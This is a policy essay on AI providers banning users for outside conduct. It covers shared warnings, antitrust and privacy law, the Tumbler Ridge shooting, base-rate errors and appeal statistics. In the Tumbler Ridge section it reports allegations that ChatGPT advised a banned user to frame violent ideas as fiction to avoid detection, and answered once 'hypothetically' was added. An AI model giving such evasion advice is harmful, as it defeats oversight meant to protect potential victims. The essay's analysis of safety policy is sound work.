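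The second flag adds evidence only if the second company finds something for itself, as Meta did after Twitch's warning. Even then, its reviewer starts out suspicious and may read an ambiguous request less generously than someone who had never heard of B. A company could reduce this effect by having one person receive the warning and another judge the chats without seeing it. Each warning should also state where the evidence came from, so that a third company can tell whether two warnings rest on separate findings or the same one.

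Companies that share warnings also have to share corrections. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If it had shared those bans, every recipient would have needed to learn of the reversals and undo any action it had taken in response. Under Lantern's rules, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a wrongly accused user would have to find out which company that was.

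### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to refuse certain customers. But in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court found it lawful for cement companies to exchange information about their customers' debts and about contractors who were trying to obtain more cement than their contracts allowed. The companies were protecting themselves against fraud, and they had not agreed on how to treat anyone.

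In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them, saying that even if the copying was unlawful, it did not justify the boycott. A joint ban on companies that copy AI models would be uncomfortably similar. Providers take less legal risk if they exchange facts and then decide separately. Promising to honour each other's bans is riskier, especially since together they could close most of the market to someone.

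The companies have little prospect of a special exemption at the moment. They have sought one to let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit covered in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that four of the companies had already coordinated a slowdown. Neither dispute is about banned users, but lawyers defending that lawsuit will probably be cautious about any new arrangement between the same companies.

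Official guidance is more likely than an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for safety cooperation, but many wanted antitrust agencies to explain what the law allows. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. The agencies are also updating their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Providers could use either process to ask about shared warnings before building a system.

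### Laws on records about people

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates organisations that regularly collect information about consumers and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and some other transactions. The information can concern a person's character or reputation, and the organisation can be a nonprofit cooperative. ChexSystems, which tells American banks about people who had problems with previous accounts, operates under the Act.

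The operator of a central list of banned AI users might therefore count as a consumer reporting agency. Lawyers could dispute this, because a chatbot account is very different from a loan and the courts don't seem to have considered the question. If the Act applied, the operator would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, show people their records, and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. A provider that rejected B because of the list would have to tell B so and identify the operator.

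The Act treats a company more leniently when it reports only its own dealings with a customer. If the first provider told the second what B did on its service, it would probably not be making a consumer report. If it also passed on something it had heard from a third provider, it could lose that protection. Providers therefore have a legal reason to share first-hand evidence directly with each other, which is also how they are least likely to count the same mistake twice.

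European law is stricter about accusations of crime. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. In *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule can cover information about criminal proceedings even if the person was never convicted. It is less clear whether a company's private conclusion that B wrote malware also counts as data about an offence, but a careful lawyer would assume it might.

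Europe does have shared warning lists, such as the one Dutch banks and insurers run for fraud under a protocol reviewed by the national data protection authority. A search reveals only that another institution has listed the person, and specialist staff then ask that institution why. A provider that wanted to share names in Europe could seek permission for something similar, country by country where necessary. Sharing fingerprints and attack patterns that identify nobody would be much simpler. But device identifiers and internet addresses often count as personal data too, so removing names is not enough to avoid the GDPR.

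AI providers also have no equivalent of the legal protection that section 314(b) gives banks. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

### What the second company could learn about B

If B opens an ordinary account with a second provider, the first could reasonably have shared the malware's fingerprint and a description of how B obtained it. The second provider would look for both on its own service and ban B if B tried again. Neither company would need B's name, and anyone else who tried the same attack would face the same response.

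The case for sharing B's name is stronger if B applies to a verified cybersecurity programme, for which the second company would relax some of its safeguards. The company could ask B for permission to contact other providers, much as an employer asks for references, and then ask them whether they had banned B for cyber misuse. B's permission would remove most of the difficulty in the United States. In Europe, it would be enough only where national law accepts consent as a basis for handling data about offences.

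If the first company reported a ban, the second should ask to see the requests and the code, and then ask B about them. B might be a professional tester who had permission to attack the system and had never heard of the verification programme. B could use the ordinary model while the company investigated. If the evidence held up, the second company could easily justify refusing the extra access, and it would be relying on what B did rather than on a rival's ban.

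A dishonest B would apply under another name or avoid the programme. Anthropic found that the operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days of being banned, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

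## Whether losing access prevents harm

Anthropic's ban on the virology platform delayed its operator by a few days. Another ban might stop someone from writing ransomware, or deny a chatbot to a person who would never have misused it. Any case for cutting people off over outside conduct depends on what a ban achieves when the provider has identified the right person.

### The chain and its weakest link

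A cut-off prevents harm only if the person would have used the model to cause that harm, and the model's help would have made it more likely or worse. The ban must also keep the person off the service, and the person must have no easily available alternative that would help as much.

Let *e* be the share of harm that a cut-off prevents. If someone would do 10% less harm without the account than with it, *e* is 0.1. Each of the four conditions contributes a fraction:

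- *u* is the share of the person's expected harm that would involve the model.
- *h* is the share of that harm that would not happen without the model's help.
- *c* is the chance that the cut-off holds.
- *r* is the share of the model's help that no substitute can replace.

Then *e* = *u* × *h* × *c* × *r*. Because the fractions multiply, one small fraction is enough to make a ban ineffective. Even if every fraction is a half, *e* is only one sixteenth, or about 6%.

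The values in this table are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much the result depends on the type of harm.

| User | *u* | *h* | *c* | *r* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker who writes threatening messages | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Malware writer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Amateur trying to make a nerve agent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30% |

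The value in the stalker's row is so low mainly because the stalker can write a threat alone or with almost any other chatbot. An amateur chemist would find it much harder to replace expert help. A small *e* can still justify a ban if the possible harm is enormous.

Multiplying averages probably overstates how much harm bans prevent. People determined enough to plan an attack are also more likely to open a second account, so *c* tends to be lowest for the users who worry providers most.

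If a model reliably refuses to help with nerve agents, *h* is already close to zero and a ban adds little. Banning someone because the model might have helped them assumes that refusals sometimes fail, which they do.

Outside conduct mostly affects *u*. A provider knows that someone it bans for writing malware with its model has tried to misuse it. If it bans A over a stalking charge, it has to guess whether A would misuse the model, and A's innocuous chats suggest that *u* is low. Bans for outside conduct will therefore usually prevent less harm than bans for misuse, unless the conduct is strong evidence of what the person will ask for.

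### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the ban in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reported that a group of staff debated notifying the police before company leaders decided that the case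 fell short of the threshold.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar solely for what she did in ChatGPT, so even the strictest use-only rule would have allowed the ban. But the ban didn't keep her off the service. O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it didn't detect her.

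Her use of the second account is less certain. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarised a later Mother Jones article that does not describe its sources. According to that article, OpenAI banned the first account over talk of attacking a well-known shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT then allegedly advised her to present violent ideas as fiction so that OpenAI would not flag her again. It also allegedly refused to answer a question about an attack, then answered when she added the word "hypothetically". In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report, which alleged that the chatbot had helped her with weapon accessories.

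Suppose all of this is accurate and the ban had held. She would have lost whatever information and encouragement ChatGPT was giving her, but she would still have had the guns she took from her home. Another company's chatbot might have replaced some of the help. People have attacked schools without a chatbot's help, so *h* could be small. But it could be large if months of conversation turned a fantasy into a plan. Better evidence may come soon, because a California judge has ordered the release of her conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

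### What a report could have done

A report to the police could have helped even if ChatGPT contributed nothing to the attack. Officers could have visited her, talked to her family and asked a judge for a warrant to remove the guns. They also knew the home's history, which OpenAI did not. After the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that officers had been there several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns and later returned them to their lawful owner. Someone who knew both that history and what was in the chats would have had much more reason to worry than someone who knew only one of them.

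A report to the police might not have been enough. The earlier visits hadn't led to a lasting solution, and officers might have dismissed the chats as morbid fantasy. But a report was more likely to help than a ban, because only the police could do anything about the guns.

OpenAI's reviewers may have applied their test correctly, since an attack in February is hardly imminent the previous June. Imminence is a sensible test for calling emergency services. But removing guns or arranging psychiatric treatment takes time, and police can do more with eight months' warning than with an hour's. The argument for a lower threshold also has to account for the harm to people reported by mistake. A crime novelist who loses an account can appeal, but an appeal does little to help if armed officers have already come to the novelist's home.

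Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. If the company had given the police its information several months earlier, it might have saved lives. Proposals to cut people off for outside conduct mostly concern information that courts and police would give the company, which can do much less with it than the police can.

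### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria for reporting accounts to police some months before her letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the revised criteria, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She did not mention searching older bans under the new criteria. If OpenAI had revised the criteria before February 10, such a search might have led it back to Van Rootselaar in time.

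She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

Companies can report users in very large numbers when the law specifies what to look for. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, or about 700 a day, to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover. It has no similar general rule for threats of violence, which are also much harder to define. OpenAI also lists 28 emergency government requests for data over the same months, but these don't show how often the company alerted authorities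 on its own initiative.

Canada's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June 2026. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that broke the rules could face a penalty of $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a larger one if prosecuted criminally.

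The chatbot's duty is to interrupt and redirect, which is different from closing the account. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about a user who may kill or seriously harm someone. These guidelines could address the question that divided OpenAI's staff. The duty to interrupt might not have helped in this case, since a user who has learned to call everything hypothetical may never express an intention.

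None of this is law yet. The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. The committee had one day of public testimony left as of December 5 and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Law professor Michael Geist expects the government to struggle to defend the bill there, and objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that it leaves dozens of important issues to future regulations. DLA Piper thinks all of the bill's provisions may take years to come into force, even if Parliament passes it quickly.

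British Columbia is suing OpenAI for negligence. Survivors and victims' families are also suing the company for negligence, having filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more since. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

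The province's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its responses, including whether those responses could influence behaviour, which is close to asking how large *h* was. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and the company is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

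### Where banned users go

Van Rootselaar stayed with the same company, but a banned user can also move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can run and no provider can withdraw. Providers have found all of these forms of displacement in their own investigations, except private use of a model on someone's own computer, which they cannot observe.

OpenAI observed in its February 2026 threat report that malicious users may turn to different AI models at different stages of their work. Its main example was a user linked to Chinese law enforcement running covert influence operations. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the user later returned with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In this case, *r* was close to zero, at least for the planning.

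The same report covered a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. Sophia (2026) reported in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* that the scam used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Banning one account in a cluster accomplishes almost nothing, so OpenAI has to find the rest.

Anthropic's investigations also support this. The virology operator came back under new identities, and the dating-app studio used three companies' models at once. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as a custom-built private AI, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Customers of a service like that may not know which company's model they are using, and if one supplier banned the seller, the seller would just switch to another. Shared warnings could help, but only among companies that take part.

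All of these examples come from operations that the companies caught and chose to report, and most involved organised groups with money or staff. Nobody writes a report about a lone user who loses an account and gives up. The threat reports therefore show that displacement happens but not how common it is, and they probably make it look more common among amateurs than it is.

Open-weight models limit what even a perfect ban could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trailed the strongest public models by an average of about three months on a combined score from many benchmarks. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is for crime, but the consequence for *r* is fairly clear. A ban from a frontier model is most useful while that model can do something dangerous that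 no open-weight model can match, and for a given task that period may be short.

Losing access to a frontier model can prevent harm while open-weight models lack the ability the banned person needs. For stalking, that period ended years ago, because old open-weight models can already write convincing messages. For advanced cyberattacks or weapons work, a new period starts whenever a frontier model gains a new ability. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could ban them too. This may be too much trouble for an amateur, but it won't stop a criminal group or a government.

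### What bans on social media achieved

No published study has tracked what people did after an AI company banned them. The evidence on social media bans is better, but it mostly concerns hateful or false posts rather than violence.

In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment and hate, including one that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism against black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined those two using more than 100 million posts and comments, comparing their members with similar Reddit users who had not belonged to them. The members were more likely to leave Reddit than the comparison users. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, as measured by a list of words typical of the two communities. The communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. But the study covered only Reddit, so it couldn't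 show what the people who left were writing elsewhere.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) addressed that gap by following two more Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels" (men who resent women for rejecting them), after each moved to its own website. Both communities shrank, became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But the remaining members each posted more, and the Trump supporters' language showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The evidence on the incels was less clear.

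Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of banned hate groups. In *Disrupting Hate* (2023), they compared changes in the behaviour of the groups' audiences with changes among other users. On average, the audiences saw and produced less hateful content after the removals. The followers closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first, but their engagement with such content also fell over time.

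After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (Stefan McCabe and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect using a panel of more than 500,000 American users. Misinformation fell sharply, including among people who had followed the removed accounts. The researchers could not say how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack and its aftermath were changing people's behaviour at the same time. Many users who had spread misinformation also left without being banned.

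Most of these benefits come from separating speakers from their audience, but a person using ChatGPT in private has no audience. Van Rootselaar did not need followers or recruits, so a ban on her could only work by depriving her of help, and none of the four studies measured that effect.

The Reddit results do carry over in one respect. Moving takes effort, and some people won't bother, even when an alternative is a few clicks away. If the same is true of chatbots, bans will stop some impulsive or half-hearted users. But the Trump supporters who followed their community to its new site were presumably among its most committed members, and they seem to have become more extreme there. A provider should likewise expect a ban to work best on the users it least needed to ban. An exception is the propagandist or scammer who uses a chatbot to write posts for other people to read. A social network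 can still cut them off from their audience, whatever model wrote the posts.

### Losing sight of the user

A provider that bans someone also stops seeing what they ask. If it would otherwise have noticed a plan and warned the police, the ban removes a chance to prevent harm. If *v* is the value of that lost chance, as a share of the same total harm, then *e* = *u* × *h* × *c* × *r* − *v*, and the ban increases harm when *v* is larger than the product of the other four terms.

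In the Takaichi case, the user still had access to ChatGPT and submitted a report on the campaign, which is how OpenAI learned that it had apparently gone ahead. If the company had banned the account at the first refused request, it might never have found out. By the time it banned the user, it knew enough to publish a detailed description of the operation, which helped others recognise it.

A ban can also lead someone to hide their activity better. Van Rootselaar knew that OpenAI had caught her once, and if Mother Jones is right, she went on to discuss violence in a form that was harder to detect. If a banned user switches to an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider can see what they do with it.

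Leaving the account open and watching it more closely, as a provider might do with A, lets the provider see what the user is doing, but only if someone at the company is paying attention. OpenAI could have read everything in Van Rootselaar's second account, which was on its own servers, but it found the account only after she had killed eight people.

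## How often decisions based on outside conduct would be wrong

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge whether Van Rootselaar was dangerous before she had hurt anybody. Most people whose chats or records look alarming will never attack anyone. How often a provider would be wrong about them depends on its reviewers' skill and, even more, on how rare dangerous users are.

### Screening everyone

Suppose a provider screens all 1 billion of its users against court records, news stories and public posts, and 1 in 100,000 of them is dangerous. That share is the base rate, the proportion of dangerous people in a group before anyone considers evidence about an individual. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows how many users are dangerous or how accurate such a screen would be.

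Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 1 billion users are dangerous, and a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. That would be impressive accuracy, but the screen would flag about 1 million harmless people along with 9,000 dangerous ones. Banning everyone it flagged would exclude about 111 harmless users for every dangerous one. For even half of the flagged users to be dangerous, the screen could wrongly flag no more than one harmless user in about 111,000.

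Psychiatrists have argued about the same problem for years. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes Szmukler's argument that violence is so rare among people with mental disorders that even a highly accurate test would produce many false alarms.

### Starting from a report

Now suppose the provider reviews only the 100,000 people named in credible reports, 2% of whom are dangerous. The reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flag 5% of the others, which is fifty times the mass screen's false-positive rate. They flag 1,800 dangerous people and 4,900 harmless ones, so about 27% of the people they flag are dangerous.

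The result is much better, even though the test is less accurate, because the base rate is 2,000 times higher. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the new odds that someone is dangerous equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up for dangerous people than for harmless ones. The odds start at 2 to 98. A flag from the reviewers has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 5, or 18, so it raises the odds to 36 to 98, a probability of 27%.

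More evidence about the individual can greatly change the probability that they are dangerous. If the provider also finds something that is 18 times as common among dangerous people as among others, such as authenticated threats, the probability rises to 87%. This holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which a ban and another company's copy of it are not.

Evidence can also count in the user's favour, as A's innocuous chats do. Suppose 95% of harmless users have innocuous chats, but so do half of dangerous users, because they are careful or use another account. For someone with a 27% chance of being dangerous, innocuous chats would lower that chance to about 16%, which is not low enough to clear A.

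Relying on reports produces far fewer false positives than screening everyone, but it misses more dangerous people. If the people in this example come from the same billion users, the reports cover only 2,000 of the 10,000 dangerous ones. The provider would miss the other 8,000 and 200 of those reported, or 8,200 in total, compared with 1,000 if it screened everyone.

### How well anyone can predict violence

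Real reviewers would probably do worse than the ones in this example. The best evidence on predicting violence comes from psychiatric hospitals and the criminal justice system, where professionals know far more about a person than a chatbot company usually does.

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals, covering 36 risk assessment tools and 10,460 people in 12 countries. Four tools had enough good data on violent reoffending for the researchers to calculate an average AUC for each. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends than to one who doesn't. The four tools scored between 0.64 and 0.72, on a scale where a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

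In the nine studies that reported both kinds of error for predictions of violence, the tools identified between 33% and 80% of the people who went on to reoffend violently, and wrongly flagged between 15% and 45% of those who did not. A tool that matched the best result on each measure would identify 80% and wrongly flag 15%. If a provider used it on the 100,000 people named in reports, it would flag 1,600 dangerous people and 14,700 harmless ones. About 10% of the people flagged would be dangerous, rather than 27%.

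The tools did better than that in the original studies, where between 30% and 74% of the people they flagged reoffended violently. An earlier meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues found a median of about 41%, according to *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*. But researchers have mostly tested such tools on offenders and forensic patients, according to *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*. Violence was much more common among the people in those studies than it would be among ordinary chatbot users, so a provider could not expect the same success with its customers. Ogonah and colleagues also rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias.

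Prediction can work much better with good data about a high-risk group. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports on computer models meant to help police find recently released offenders who are likely to reoffend. About 89% of the people the models flagged for any new crime went on to commit one, and 85% of those flagged for violent crime went on to commit a violent crime. A provider would have neither the national database nor a user base of recently released offenders. Still, the results suggest that violence can sometimes be predicted, and a provider would be foolish to ignore a detailed police assessment of one of its users.

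Suicide and self-harm are also rare and hard to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found likelihood ratios between 6 and 10 for the algorithms it reviewed, well below the 18 assumed in the example above. With a base rate of 2%, only 11% to 17% of the people such an algorithm flagged would be at real risk.

Predictions about the near future are even harder. *Suicide risk assessment* models doctors' predictions of suicide among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals. Doctors would make about 77 false predictions for each correct one when predicting over a year, and at least 4,600 when predicting over a single day, because so few of the patients who will eventually kill themselves do so that day. OpenAI's reviewers face the same problem when they look for an imminent risk before contacting the police.

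A provider would have even less evidence for judging C, who posts extremist material. Many governments and security agencies use the VERA-2R tool to assess people who might commit extremist violence, but *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found no published study showing that its ratings predict future attacks.

Reviewers who know little about somebody may also err on the side of suspicion. In *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, a worker at a Swedish emergency psychiatric unit said that staff might rate an unfamiliar patient's risk as high "just to be safe". A colleague thought this did little harm, because nobody would treat the patient badly for it. A provider's reviewers will know almost nothing about most of the people named in reports, and those people could lose their accounts if they are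 rated as high risk.

All of these tools predict violence or self-harm by any means, but a provider needs to predict harm that involves its model. If 41% of the people a tool flags turn out to be violent, and only half of those would have used a chatbot to help, the tool is right about misuse for only about 20% of the people it flags.

### How likely is likely enough

A provider can reasonably act on a suspicion that is probably wrong. People evacuate buildings when fire alarms go off, even though most alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and a fire could kill them. A provider can use the same reasoning to set a threshold for cutting someone off.

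Let *p* be the probability that the user is dangerous and *H* the harm they threaten. As before, *e* is the share of that harm that a cut-off prevents. If the user is harmless, the cut-off has a cost, *C*, such as lost work and the insult of a false accusation. The expected benefit of acting is therefore *p* × *e* × *H*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The provider should act when the benefit is larger, which happens when

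*p* > *C* / (*eH* + *C*).

Suppose the threatened harm is 100 times as bad as a harmless person's loss of access, so that *H* is 100 and *C* is 1. If a ban would prevent a tenth of the harm, it is justified when the chance that the person is dangerous is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it would prevent half, the threshold is about 2%. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged by the mass screen are dangerous, which is below both thresholds. The reviewers who are right 27% of the time are well above both. With the best error rates from the hospital studies, the reviewers would be right 10% of the time, which is barely enough to justify a ban that prevents a tenth of the harm.

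A shorter suspension lowers the threshold because it does less damage to a harmless user. In the table, the damage from a suspension is assumed to be a tenth of the damage from a ban.

| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Threshold for a ban (*C* = 1) | Threshold for a suspension (*C* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |

A suspension may also prevent less harm than a ban, since a dangerous user can wait for it to end. If it burdens the user a tenth as much as a ban but prevents only a tenth as much harm, the threshold doesn't change. A provider should therefore prefer a suspension when the danger is greatest for a short period, such as the weeks after a stalker's victim moves house, or when staff will use the time to investigate. Suspending someone for two weeks and then restoring the account without learning anything is much harder to justify.

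The top row of the table may describe many stalking cases. If *e* is 0.01, the provider should be at least 50% sure before it bans anyone, unless the harm is much greater than 100. A ban also hurts some users more than others. For a programmer whose job depends on the model, *C* might be 10 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold at *e* = 0.1 from 9% to 50%.

Reporting someone to the police can harm an innocent person far more than a ban. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Suppose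 that much time in custody is 50 times as bad for an innocent person as losing a chatbot, and the threatened harm is 100 times as bad. The probability threshold for reporting is then 50%, even if a report would prevent half the harm. But police can often prevent more than a ban can, and the threatened death of a child is surely more than 100 times as bad as a lost account, so a report may still be right at a much lower probability.

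The formula gives strange results for catastrophes. If *H* is a million and a ban would prevent 30% of the harm, the threshold is about 1 in 300,000. That is lower than the base rate of 1 in 100,000, so by the formula the provider should ban everyone, including people it knows nothing about. Graded access is a better response because it withholds only the dangerous capability.

### What companies publish about their mistakes

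No provider publishes an error rate for decisions based on outside conduct. The closest figures are counts of bans and appeals, which mostly concern what people did on the service. The table shows the counts from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) and from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
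|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that users appealed in the latest period, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If every ban that nobody appealed was correct, the error rate was under 0.4%. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate could be almost anywhere between these two, or even outside them, because the users who don't appeal may include innocent people who simply switched to Gemini as well as scammers with too many fake accounts to appeal each ban.

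The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more generous on appeal, or received more appeals from people with good cases.

Anthropic's own reviewers also decide the appeals, so these figures count a ban as correct when a reviewer wrongly rejects the appeal, and as a mistake when a reviewer wrongly grants it. Counted this way, OpenAI's reversal of its ban on Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend would be a corrected mistake, although her lawyers think OpenAI was wrong to lift the ban.

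Reversal rates on social media vary with who decides and which cases reach them. *DSA appeals*, a blog post analysing disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act, calculated that large platforms reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided, and TikTok did so in 46.2%. An independent body in Dublin, the Appeals Centre Europe, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its decisions on content removals, suspensions and similar disputes, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People with strong cases are probably more willing to take them to an outside body, so that share isn't a measure of how often platforms are wrong overall.

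Some corrections don't appear as appeals. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of users and restored their access the same day, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Many of Anthropic's bans are unrelated to danger. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, so Anthropic could correctly ban a student in an unsupported country who is not dangerous.

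OpenAI gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals on its main transparency page, though it publishes separate statistics for the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts some warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. The company's EU report for 2024 has a section on its "possible rate of error" but gives no rate. The section describes OpenAI's human reviewers and reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test, which doesn't show how often either model is wrong.

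OpenAI disclosed in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but, as Rijo notes, it did not say how many led to arrests or charges. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, but it has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals or the number of mistaken bans. Outside reviewers could measure errors better by deciding a random sample of bans again, including those nobody appealed, without knowing the original result. They could do the same with reports the company dismissed, to estimate how many dangerous people it missed.

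### Mistakes that come with outside evidence

Some mistakes are much more likely when the evidence comes from outside the service, starting with mistaken identity.

In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. By the time his lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it covered 8,185 people whose files contained similar alerts. An AI provider that searched court records by name would repeat this mistake on a larger scale. If 1,000 of its users share a defendant's name, at least 999 of them are the wrong person. If the provider also compares dates of birth, the chance that any of those 999 still matches falls to about 5%. But the defendant may not have an account, and then any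 match is wrong.

Malicious reports are harder to catch because they name the right person. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices" may face action themselves. That should discourage obviously baseless reports, but a careful liar will send one that looks well founded, perhaps with edited screenshots.

The provider's own rule will also increase the number of malicious reports, because more people will send false ones once they learn that a report can close someone's account. Suppose this adds 100,000 harmless people to the 100,000 in the earlier example. The base rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the same reviewers are correct in only 15% of the cases they flag, down from 27%. If the false reports include convincing evidence, reviewers will also wrongly flag more than 5% of harmless people, which would lower the figure further.

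Some decisions would be wrong because they rely on charges that prosecutors later drop. A newspaper may report someone's arrest on its front page and never mention that the case collapsed. A provider that acts on the article will keep relying on it unless someone later checks the court file. Automated news searches would make this worse, because they would find many more stories about accusations than about their withdrawal.

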